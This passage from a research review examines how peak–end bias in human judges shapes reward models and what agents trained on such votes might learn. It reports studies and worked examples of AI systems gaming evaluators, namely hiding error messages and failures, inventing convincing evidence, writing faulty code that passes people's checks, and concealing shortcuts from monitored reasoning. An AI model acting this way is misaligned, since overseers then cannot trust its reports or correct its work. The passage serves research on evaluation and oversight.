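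A learning algorithm can introduce its own peak bias even when the rewards are correct. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) had a small neural network estimate the value of two ten-step paths. One path gave a reward of 2 at every step, while the other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the rest. With later rewards slightly discounted, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the other 12.81.

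The network nevertheless valued the path with the peak more highly when it passed a moderate share of each error in its estimates back to earlier states and used a simple training rule with a fixed step size. The large reward produced a large update, which distorted the network's other estimates. This bias disappeared with RMSprop, a training rule that scales down unusually large updates. Developers usually train language models with a similar rule, so this source of bias may matter less for agents than the votes do.

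### Reward models that remember

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) let a step's reward depend on everything that came before it, rather than on that step alone. ("Non-Markovian" means that the current state doesn't contain all the relevant information.) Their learner sees one score for each run and has to infer the rewards of the steps. This is multiple instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole collection of items rather than to individual items.

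Their models process a run one step at a time and keep a short internal summary of it, called a hidden state. In one task, an agent has to collect a key before it can earn any reward from a treasure. The treasure looks the same with or without the key, so a model can't predict the reward by scoring each position separately, but it can if its hidden state records that the agent has the key.

Early and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, including one in which a spacecraft had to land, take off again and hover. On the key task, the mean squared error in predicted scores was 7.76 for the additive model and 0.39 for their preferred model, which has memory. Agents trained with the preferred model generally came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and the hidden information, and exceeded it on two tasks. However, all the scores came from a formula rather than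 from people.

The same kind of memory could reproduce a peak–end judge's scores exactly. The hidden state only needs to hold the highest value so far and the latest value. Each step's reward is then the change it makes to the peak–end score of the run so far, with the score starting at zero. The table shows these rewards for the two runs.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
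|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady run, value to the user | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Steady run, learned reward | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Showy run, value to the user | 1 | 0 | 6 | −1 | 4 | 10 |
| Showy run, learned reward | 1 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The learned rewards are still summed over steps, but the totals now match the peak–end judge's scores of 3 and 5. The steady agent gets no reward after its first step, although each later step is just as useful to the user. A reward model that gives a complete run a single score can learn the same scores without dividing them among the steps.

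### Reward models that weight some moments more

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, went further and let the model give moments unequal weights. They cite Kahneman's work on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments as one reason. Their model scores a clip as follows:

Score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Each moment's reward r depends on the clip up to that moment, while its weight w depends on the whole clip. The weights always add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. The peak–end rule is a special case, in which the showy run has weights of 0, 0, ½, 0 and ½ and scores 5.

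This test used human votes instead of the simulated labels in the earlier tests. The researchers compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task themselves, then used the reward models fitted to their votes to train agents on existing recordings of behaviour. The table gives average performance on three groups of tasks, measured by the benchmarks' own standards.

| Source of the reward | Four-legged robot in a maze | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
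|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Model with memory and equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| Benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The unequal weights helped most in the maze and hardly at all with the robot arm. In examples from the maze, the weights rose sharply at critical events, such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over. This fits the idea that a few moments decide people's votes, but the extra weight may have been justified, since a robot on its back can't reach the goal.

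The simpler models did worse on human votes than on labels from a simulated judge that added up the benchmark's rewards. Kim and colleagues found that people often disagreed with this judge, partly because they noticed context that it missed, such as the robot's direction. The result is evidence that people didn't simply add up these rewards, but not that they followed the peak–end rule.

When the agent trains, it receives only the rewards r, without the weights w. This could remove some of the judges' bias if the model put all their extra attention to peaks into the weights, because the rewards could then still reflect what each step was worth. But the votes don't determine how the model splits a step's contribution between weight and reward. A peak contributes 3 to the score with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 6, or with a weight of 0.2 and a reward of 15. In the second case, the agent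 would receive a greatly inflated reward.

Newer methods apply unequal weights directly in DPO. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone agents to respect users' privacy preferences. The designers chose to give more weight to steps such as denying an app a permission than to neutral steps that only carry out the task.

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) instead compute the weights from the policy during training. A token gets more weight if its implicit reward is large and the original model was fairly certain what to write at that point. For one model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the win rate on a test of chat answers from 40.8 percent with ordinary DPO to 50.6 percent, but lowered the score on another test from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

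The training data in that study were single answers ranked by a reward model, not agent runs. If someone applied the method to votes from peak–end judges, the implicit rewards would probably be largest in the final report and around the most striking step. The method would then give those parts even more weight.

### Why a better fit can copy the bias

Developers usually check a reward model by testing how well it predicts new votes, as Chi and colleagues did. This test can favour the wrong model if the new votes share the old votes' bias. The next table compares three reward models on votes from peak–end judges for the two-run example. Developers fit a reward model by minimising the penalty shown in the table, so lower is better.

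| What the reward model has learned | Predicted chance of a vote for the showy run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's true benefit | 0.7% | 4.41 |
| Nothing, so it predicts an even split | 50% | 0.69 |
| The judges' peak–end scores | 88% | 0.37 |

The model with information about what benefits the user gets the worst result, far behind one that has learned nothing. Collecting more votes from the same judges would only make the preference for the copied bias more certain, but random mistakes tend to cancel out. Early and colleagues tested their models on four tasks with some of the labels swapped at random. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30 percent before their preferred model did as badly as the additive model did with none swapped. This shows that their model tolerates random errors, but a peak–end bias pushes the votes in the same direction every time.

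An additive model that cannot reproduce the extra weight judges give the peak may compensate by overvaluing whatever tends to accompany it, such as charts, so a poor fit isn't necessarily safer. A better fit can also help. Agents trained with Preference Transformer did better by the benchmarks' own standards, so its extra flexibility must have captured something useful. If judges give the ending more weight because it leaves the user better or worse off, as the regret and bootstrapped-return models allow, a reward model should learn that too.

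Predicting people's reactions and inferring what they want can also require different evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot's movements. They tried two assumptions about how people saw the robot's behaviour before stepping in, either that it got steadily worse or, based on the peak–end rule, that it improved to a peak and then declined.

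Comparisons built from the robot's behaviour before the correction were useful for predicting when people would step in. Comparisons between the corrected movement and the robot's planned one were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, but Wang and Fitzgerald trained a separate value function for each.

Early and colleagues describe a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. If the ratings follow the peak–end rule, the agent may learn to spend more of the budget on a few key moments. They leave open whether an agent should maximise a reward that includes this bias or one that excludes it, but argue that the reward model needs to represent the bias in either case. However, an agent can't tell from ratings alone which part is bias, because a customer who truly values a spectacular last day and one who merely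 remembers it best can give the same number of stars.

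## What would an agent trained on these judgments learn to do?

An agent that maximised a peak–end score would put its effort into the end of the run and perhaps one outstanding step. Other steps would matter only if they helped with these. This follows from the formula, but no published experiment appears to have trained an agent on votes known to follow the peak–end rule. Researchers have found some similar behaviour in systems trained on human approval, though it had other causes.

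### Ten units of effort

Suppose a run has ten middle steps and a final step, each worth 3 to the user, and the agent has ten units of effort to spend on improving them. A unit spent checking a middle step raises its value by 2, and the agent can check each middle step only once. A unit spent polishing the final step raises its value by 1. The user's benefit is the total value of all the steps.

| How the agent spends its effort | Best step | Final step | User's benefit | Peak–end score |
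|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 3 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| 10 checking | 5 | 3 | 53 | 4 |
| 8 checking, 2 polish | 5 | 5 | 51 | 5 |
| 5 checking, 5 polish | 8 | 8 | 48 | 8 |
| 10 polish | 13 | 13 | 43 | 13 |

Checking is worth twice as much to the user as polish, but a peak–end judge would almost always choose the fully polished run over the fully checked one. The first check raises the best step from 3 to 5 and the score by 1. The other nine add nothing, because no middle step can exceed 5. Once the final step is also the best step, each unit of polish raises both the best-step and final-step halves of the score.

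The polished run wins whatever weights the judge gives the peak and the end. It always scores 13, while the checked run scores between 3 and 5. A judge who used the worst step instead of the best would also prefer the polished run, by 8 to 3.

Milder biases can also lead a judge to prefer the polished run. A judge who adds up the step scores but counts the last one twice gives both runs 56, and would prefer the polished run if the last step counted for any more than that. A judge whose score is 90 percent plain average and 10 percent peak–end slightly prefers the polished run (4.82 to 4.74), because each check raises the average of eleven steps by less than 0.2.

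The example overstates how many points polish can add, since there is a limit to how much a report can be improved. If polish could add no more than 3 points, the agent would spend three units on it and score 6. The score would be the same whether the agent used the other seven units for checking or wasted them, so training on these scores would not favour either. But the user would get 50 if the agent used them for checking and 36 if it wasted them.

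### Why the agent has to remember its best moment

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can ignore the rewards it has already earned, because they add the same amount to its total whatever it does next. This no longer works when the score depends on the best step, since a new step raises the score only if it is better than every earlier step.

Let m be the value of the best step so far, x the value of the next step, s the current state and s′ the state after the next step. The best score the agent can expect is then:

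Before the final step: V(s, m) = the highest average of V(s′, max(m, x)) over the available actions

At the final step: V(s, m) = the highest average of ½ max(m, x) + ½ x over the available actions

A middle step can therefore help by setting a new best or by leaving the agent in a better position to finish. The second gives the agent a reason to do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the data it needs for a good final chart. The agent is most likely to skip work whose benefit doesn't show in the ending, such as a check that usually finds nothing.

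*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows why the agent needs to know m. In its example, an agent that has already earned 6 chooses between a risky action, which gives 12 or 0 with equal chances, and a safe one, which gives 9 or 7. The table also shows which action a peak–end judge would favour if the choice came either mid-run, before a final step worth 5, or at the end of the run.

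| With 6 already earned | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the action itself | 6 | 8 |
| Average value of the best step | 9 | 8 |
| Average peak–end score, as a middle step | 7 | 6.5 |
| Average peak–end score, as the final step | 7.5 | 8 |

If the gamble fails, the agent's best step is still the earlier 6. Without that 6, the safe action would also give the higher average for the best step. A user who benefits from the sum should always want the safe action, but an agent maximising a peak–end score would gamble in the middle of the run and play safe at the end.

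Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek the highest single reward. In one test, an agent had 11 moves to collect gold on a grid. The bottom row gave a total of 27.5, with a best single reward of 6, and the top row gave 26.8, with a best of 9. In all ten training runs, the agent that maximised the total learned to take the bottom row, and the one that sought the highest single reward learned to take the top row. Early in training, the second agent also crossed squares that took away 8 points to reach the 9, because losses along the way did not affect its objective.

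The lost total was small, and seeking a maximum can be the right goal. Gottipati and colleagues developed the method for drug discovery, where a chemist may need only the best molecule that a search finds. Similarly, a user who asks an agent for one good slogan may need only the best one it writes.

Their learning rule replaces the sum in the usual equation with a maximum. According to Veviurko and colleagues, Cui and Yu proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective* (2023) that this works only when actions have predictable results. With the risky and safe actions above, for example, the rule would average over possible futures before taking the maximum, and so wrongly choose the safe action as the one that leads to the highest best step.

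*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general solution. The method adds a running record, such as the best or worst reward so far, to what the agent observes. It rewards each step by how much that step changes the overall score, as in the table of learned rewards for the steady and showy runs. The paper proves that a policy earns the same expected score in the new problem as in the original, so standard algorithms can find the best policy. In a simulated Moon landing, agents penalised for their top speed balanced speed against the other goals better than agents penalised for their speed at every moment.

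The worst moment has a similar effect. In a two-step example by Nägele and colleagues, the agent maximises its lowest reward, and the right second action depends on whether the first reward was 1 or −1. If the judge remembers the worst step, smaller mistakes may not lower the score once the agent has made a serious one. In a run that already contains a step worth −5, another worth −4 doesn't change the score unless it comes last.

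An agent built on a language model usually has a record of the run in its input, so it can look up its earlier steps. Training algorithms that compare the scores of whole attempts don't need a special equation for the value of each step. An agent could therefore learn to seek peaks through ordinary training, if it sometimes tries this and the reward model scores those runs highly.

### Six predictions and how to test them

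To test what an agent learns from peak–end judgments, a researcher could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, with the same amount of training. One copy would learn from votes that follow the peak–end rule, and the control would learn from the sum of accurate ratings of the steps. The researcher could use simulated judges to fix the rule exactly, then run a second experiment with people's votes.

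Based on the effort example, an agent trained on these judgments would learn to produce more polished endings and final reports. Reports are especially easy to polish because the agent writes them, and they typically refer to only a small share of its actions.

The prediction that agents will favour one striking result over steady work assumes that the judge gives the best step extra weight. Suppose the agent can spend several units on the same middle step, with the first adding 2 and each further unit adding 1. Compared with checking every middle step once, putting all ten units into one step raises the peak–end score from 4 to 8.5 but lowers the value to the user from 53 to 44. This is one of the weaker predictions, because studies of how people judge their days and weeks found that they give little extra weight to the best moments.

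Better evidence shows that people give extra weight to the worst moment, which gives an agent a reason to avoid visible failures or hide them. Suppose one middle step in a run is worth −5 and all the others are worth 3. A judge who averages the worst and last steps gives the run −1. If the agent hides the failure from the judge, the score is 3, and the judge would choose this version 98 percent of the time. The same incentive could discourage the agent from running useful tests, because the judge might see one fail.

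A failure lowers the score more when it comes at the end. If the −5 came last, it would be both the worst step and the ending, and the score would be −5 instead of −1. Agents that can choose the order of their work should therefore learn to put risky steps early. This can help the user, who then has more time to respond to a problem, so putting risky steps early is not in itself a sign of harm.

The agent would also face no direct pressure to remove filler, because filler doesn't change a peak–end score. But longer runs have more chances to contain an extreme moment. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of producing a striking result, the chance of at least one is 65 percent after ten attempts and 96 percent after thirty, so a judge who remembers the best step would reward persistence. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a visible failure, the chance of at least one is 25 percent in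 a 28-step run and 63 percent in a 100-step run, so a judge who remembers the worst step would reward stopping sooner. Real votes may favour longer runs for other reasons, as they did on DSArena.

Finally, an agent could learn to follow a late failure with something milder, as in the cold-water experiment. Suppose a run ends with a step worth −5, and the agent then renames files, a step worth −0.5. The score rises from −5 to −2.75, and the judge would prefer the longer run 90 percent of the time even though it is worse for the user.

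| Predicted behaviour | Condition | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Polished endings and reports | Polish takes time or tokens from work that the ending doesn't reveal | The agent trained on votes spends no more on its endings than the control |
| One striking result | Judges give the best step extra weight, and the agent can concentrate its effort | The quality of its steps is no more uneven |
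| Avoided or hidden failures | Judges weight the worst step and are unlikely to find the failure themselves | It runs as many tests and reports as large a share of its failures |
| Risky steps placed early | The agent can reorder its work without changing the risk | It puts risky steps in the same places |
| Wasted steps remain | Judges don't count the cost, and extra steps don't change the peak or end | It removes wasted steps as quickly as the control |
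| Mild steps after a late failure | The agent decides when to stop, and judges treat the added steps as the ending | It adds no more minor work after late failures |

If these experiments used real votes, a negative result could mean that the judges didn't follow the rule. The researcher would have to find out how the judges weighted the steps before concluding that an agent can't learn the behaviour.

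### What training on approval has produced

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses judges who see only part of what an agent does. These judges weigh everything correctly but have to guess what they can't see. In one example, an agent is supposed to install two pieces of software, and the judge reads a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece of software, the agent either hid a failed installation or never tried. A judge who thinks hiding is unlikely prefers that log to one showing an error, so the agent learns to hide errors.

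A judge who is too suspicious can teach the agent to report too much. For example, a successful installation normally prints no message. If the judge takes that silence to mean the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy for the user, the agent leads judges to overestimate its work more, so it looks better. In the second problem, overjustification, the agent leads judges to underestimate its work less but serves the user less well than that policy does. They prove that an agent that looks as good as possible but isn't the best for the user must show at least one of these problems when compared with a policy that is best for the user but doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

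The proof rests on a simple identity:

Apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the first agent has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the second, judges must overestimate the first agent by more than the second, underestimate it by less, or both. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, which learns from the same mistaken judgments.

The effort example has the same structure if a judge estimates a run's total by multiplying its peak–end score by the run's 11 steps. The fully checked run then looks worth 44 instead of 53, and the fully polished run looks worth 143 instead of 43. But this judge makes a mistake in combining the steps, whereas the judges Lang and colleagues study make mistakes because they can't see everything. Lang and colleagues' theory and simulations therefore support the prediction about hidden failures but provide no evidence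 about peaks or endings.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people's judgments of a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model answered questions about long passages, arguing for its answers, and wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests.

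The question-answering models learned from reward models fitted to human judgments. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each task. This imitated the evaluators, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs before and after training.

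| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness doesn't explain why they made more errors.

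In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this evidence. The training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage. The language model could therefore still learn to sound right, but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

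Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences, this time with the full passages and a newer language model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and correctness no longer fell as the reward increased.

Chandna and colleagues then cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer language model and its reasoning, to isolate the effect of the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of correctness. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but not all of the original result.

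They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also accept the general claim that training on people's feedback can reward misleading them, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged single answers and programs, so their study shows at most that training can exploit what people fail to check, and can't show whether the position of an error matters.

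More recent evidence about disclosure comes from a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). During the run, shortcut-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

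If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned. The run was small and not part of any released model.

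The incident supports the prediction that penalising visible failures can teach a model to stop showing them. But the penalty depended on what the model wrote, wherever it appeared, not on a vote on a whole run. Like the other two studies, the incident doesn't isolate the effect of peak–end weighting.

### What could keep the effect small

Developers rarely train agents on human votes alone. Many agents learn mainly from automatic tests of the result, which can reward careful work. Suppose that in the effort example, 90 percent of fully checked runs pass such a test, but only 10 percent of fully polished runs do. The judge scores the polished runs 9 points higher, but a bonus of more than 11.25 points for passing the test would make checking the better choice.

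An automatic test has to cover what the user needs. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model on only the two easiest automatic tests for each task, and it learned to write faulty programs that people accepted. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. An automatic test also gives an agent no reason to disclose a problem that the test can't detect.

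Developers can also mix the judge's peak–end score with ratings of individual steps. Suppose those ratings are accurate and the training reward is a weighted average of their sum and the judge's score. Putting all effort into polish then earns more reward than putting it all into checking only if the judge's score has a weight of more than 53 percent. This threshold depends on the scales of the two scores, so a developer would have to calculate it for each case.

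Another option is to set separate requirements for success and safety. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to train an agent to reach a reward threshold while keeping penalties within a set limit. Once the agent's best result meets the reward threshold, it gains nothing by improving that result further. It could still neglect ordinary steps that affect neither the reward threshold nor the penalty limit.

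Training methods also often limit how far the policy may drift from the starting model. A common method subtracts β times a drift penalty from the score, where β is a constant. At the optimum, the odds of one run against another equal their odds under the starting model times e^(d/β), where d is the first run's score minus the second's.

Suppose the starting model produces the fully checked run 99 percent of the time and the fully polished run 1 percent of the time, and the polished run scores 9 points higher. Training raises the share of polished runs to only 2 percent with β at 10, but to 17 percent with β at 3 and 99 percent with β at 1. A strong limit can therefore keep the effect small even if the judges are badly biased, but it also holds back useful changes. If the starting model polished 99 percent of its runs, the same limit would make it harder for unbiased judges to teach it to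 check its work.

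## Does changing when and how judges see a run reduce the distortions?

Changing when and how judges see a run partly reduces the distortions. Asking judges to rate a run in parts can reduce the influence of order, if a fixed formula then combines the ratings. Better displays help people find errors and recall what an agent did. But much of the evidence comes from sports footage, chatbots, robot videos and records of discomfort. The studies that used agent runs did not measure how much weight people gave to the peak or the ending.

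### One verdict or several

A judge can rate a run once after it ends, keep updating an opinion as it unfolds, or rate each part separately. Smith, Greenlees and Manley (2009) ran the ultimate frisbee experiment mentioned earlier, with 240 club players. Those who gave one rating at the end put more weight on the early clips, while those who updated after every clip did not. Another group rated only at the end but had pauses between the clips, and their results suggest that the repeated rating, rather than the extra time, prevented the early clips from getting more weight.

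Rating as you go doesn't always prevent distortion in the final rating, though. In the study that showed robot videos in three orders, people rated every video, but their final ratings still fell sharply when the failures came last. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, paid workers marked each of a chatbot's replies during a short conversation and then rated the chatbot overall. Marks for later replies tended to predict the overall rating more strongly than marks for earlier ones. This may be a recency bias, but the first replies were mostly greetings, so workers also had good reason to care less about them.

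The frisbee players kept revising one opinion, while the other two groups rated parts and then formed a new impression of the whole. If a developer trains on that new impression, the earlier ratings have no direct effect on what the agent learns. In the earlier example, a judge who rated every step accurately would give the steady run the higher total. But if the developer then asked which run was better, and the judge answered by the peak–end rule, the judge would still usually pick the showy run.

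Rating parts of a run also doesn't remove the effect of the order in which a judge sees two whole runs. *Save the last dance for me* reports that later performers in the Eurovision Song Contest got higher scores, whether juries scored each song immediately or at the end. Figure skaters who performed later also got higher scores, even though judges scored each skater straight away. Developers can easily randomise which run comes first, so that neither agent benefits on average.

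### Choosing at every turn

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* also compared several ways of judging chatbots. In one, a worker chatted with two chatbots at once and chose between their replies at every turn. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and both chatbots continued from there. In another, workers read two finished conversations and chose the better chatbot. The other two were the methods described earlier, marking single replies and rating one chatbot overall.

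The researchers tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots. In each pair, they expected one chatbot to be better because it gave longer replies, was a larger model, or had extra training on conversations. The table shows how often each method favoured that chatbot when workers judged which one they would rather talk to.

| Method | Longer replies | Larger model | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
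| Choose a reply at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between finished conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Mark each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method did best on all three pairs of chatbots. Choosing at every turn worked very well when one chatbot often gave replies that made little sense, perhaps because such replies are easier to notice during a conversation than when reading it afterwards. Comparing finished conversations was better at revealing small differences that build up over time.

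A higher percentage means that a method separates the chatbots more clearly, which doesn't mean it judges them more accurately. Seeing replies side by side makes differences in length obvious, so if workers prefer long replies, the methods that look best in the first column may be the ones most open to that bias.

Choosing at every turn would also prevent the judge from seeing where either agent's own decisions led, because both agents would have to continue from the step the judge chose. If one agent picked the wrong column early on and the judge rejected that step, the judge could not find out whether the agent would have noticed its mistake.

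The two methods that compare chatbots took about the same amount of paid work, 5.7 and 6.0 hours for each pair of chatbots and question. But workers judged far fewer conversations in that time when they chose at every turn. That works out to about nine minutes per conversation, including the chatting, versus just over one minute for each comparison of finished conversations.

### Adding up the parts

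How judges' ratings of the parts are combined can greatly affect the result. The chatbot with extra training won 80 percent of single choices between replies. Leaving out the first turn raised its win rate to 82 percent. Counting each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot won more of the remaining turns raised it to 93 percent, using the same votes. The researchers chose the settings that separated the chatbots best, so a developer who wants an unbiased comparison should choose the formula before looking at the results.

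The formula also has to account for serious harm. Suppose judges rate ten parts of a run from 1 to 7. One agent does nine parts perfectly but deletes the only copy of a contract in the tenth, so it gets nine 7s and a 1, an average of 6.4. Another agent gets a 6 on every part and damages nothing, but its average is 6.0. Even the lowest rating is too high for the deletion. Either a separate question about lasting damage or a rule that one such event outweighs everything else would solve this.

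Rating a run in large parts takes less time than rating every step. In 2000, Dan Ariely and Gal Zauberman reported that an experience's trend affected people's overall ratings less when the experience came in separate parts. Agent runs often have natural parts, such as cleaning data, fitting a model and writing a report. But the peak–end rule can still apply within each part, so the ratings depend heavily on where the parts begin and end.

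The next table assumes that the judge rates each part of the showy run by averaging its best and last steps, and that the developer averages those ratings, weighted by the number of steps in each part. Each of the steady run's steps is worth 3, so it scores 3 however the judge divides it. The showy run's steps average 2, so it should score lower.

| Parts of the showy run | Combined score | Preferred run |
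|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 6, −1, 4) | 5.0 | Showy |
| (1), (0, 6), (−1, 4) | 4.2 | Showy |
| (1, 0), (6, −1), (4) | 2.0 | Steady |
| (1), (0), (6), (−1), (4) | 2.0 | Steady |

The second and third rows both use three parts, but a different run is rated higher in each. In the second, two parts end on a high point, which hides the weak steps before it. If agents could choose the boundaries, they could learn to end each part with something impressive. Developers should set the boundaries by a rule that agents can't influence, and make the parts as small as is practical.

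### Graphs, replays and highlighted moments

Changing the display can affect whether people take length into account. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) repeated Varey and Kahneman's task, in which people judge someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. Some of the 113 students saw the ratings as a list of numbers, and others saw them on a bar chart with room for ten bars, which represented 50 minutes. Students who saw lists largely ignored whether an episode lasted 15, 25 or 35 minutes, while those who saw charts judged longer episodes to be clearly worse.

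To test whether the charts had only reminded students how long an episode could last, a third group saw lists with blank spaces for the unused intervals. They neglected duration about as much as the first group. In a second experiment with 120 students, duration neglect partly returned when the charts stopped where the episode ended. Liersch and McKenzie conclude that people were judging how much of the chart the bars filled. If a judge compares timelines of a 10-minute run and a 30-minute run, the two therefore need the same scale, because stretching both to the width of the screen would hide the difference in length.

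There is no sign that charts made people rely less on peaks and endings. The peak–end rule best explained the answers of 19 percent of students who saw plain lists, 58 percent of those who saw lists with blank spaces, and 34 percent of those who saw charts. Each group had fewer than 40 people, and the results for the two kinds of list differed more from each other than either did from the result for charts. Someone would also have to rate every step of an agent run before it could be charted.

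Of the students who saw plain lists in the same experiment, three times as many averaged all the ratings as followed the peak–end rule. But when Liersch and McKenzie averaged the students' answers before comparing them with each rule, the two rules fitted about equally well (correlations of 0.87 and 0.84). A developer who fits one formula to everyone's pooled votes could therefore misjudge how most people decide.

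Another option is to let judges rewatch a run. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, collected human preferences between short videos of simulated agents. They warn that people may give extra weight to the later and more intense parts of a video, although their learning method assumes that people give every moment equal weight. They hoped to "partially mitigate" this problem by playing the two videos side by side in an endless loop, with no time limit.

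This work did not compare looping videos with videos that play once, so it doesn't show whether looping helps. Looping could plausibly help with short clips, because a judge can vote at any point in the loop and the ending need not be the last thing they see. But an average DSArena run lasts 12 minutes, so watching two runs twice would take 48 minutes. A faster replay would save time but make the steps harder to follow.

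A display can also point judges to details they might miss. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) does this for videos of a robot arm moving cans from one table to another. Judges can use buttons to jump to moments such as collisions, and charts show the feature, such as the robot's speed, on which each video differs most from the average. The system starts with pairs of videos that differ clearly, which helps people work out what they care about, and it repeats some pairs to check whether their answers are consistent.

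In a test with 42 people, half used this system and half used an ordinary display of two videos. Each person judged 105 pairs and saw ten of them again at various points. People using this system gave the same answer on repeated pairs 89 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for people using the ordinary display. They took 39 percent longer, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12, but did not find the work more mentally demanding.

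Consistency doesn't show that judges have become less biased, since someone who always followed the peak–end rule would also be consistent. Users of the new system were about as likely to feel that they were overlooking important details (3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.0). And because the system highlights collisions and unusual values, it could lead people to give extreme moments more weight. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and their videos lasted no more than eight seconds.

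### Diagrams of an agent's work

For agents, the closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies that turned the record of a run into a diagram. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of agents reviewed finished runs. In some sessions, they had only the chat, with a progress list and the final output. In others, they also had a workflow view, a graph of the agent's steps that showed how data passed from one to the next. They could open each step to see its input and output.

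People recalled 94 percent of the agent's main steps with the workflow view and 78 percent without it. They also answered 82 percent of questions about the process correctly with the view and 57 percent without it. In 15 of 23 sessions with the view, they correctly said that the task had failed, compared with 7 of 23 without it. The benefit varied with the kind of error.

| Error | Noticed the failure with chat only | Noticed the failure with workflow view |
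|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a job candidate's fictional location as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two groups of articles went to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A required list of non-fiction books was missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent did not filter out old customer reviews | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The view helped most with the articles and the book list, where the mistake changed the shape of the graph. One participant noticed that the graph had two branches instead of three. The view helped least with the fictional location, because the graph looked the same whether the place was real or not. The guessed ticket price in the aquarium task was a similar error, so a diagram probably would not have exposed it either.

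This difference may help explain why an earlier redesign, which combined the full record with a checklist, made people more confident in their mistakes but barely improved their accuracy. Wu and colleagues also found that people did best when they compared sources, such as the instructions and the output. They reached the right verdict in 17 of 23 sessions when they did this, but in 1 of 10 when they looked at the output alone.

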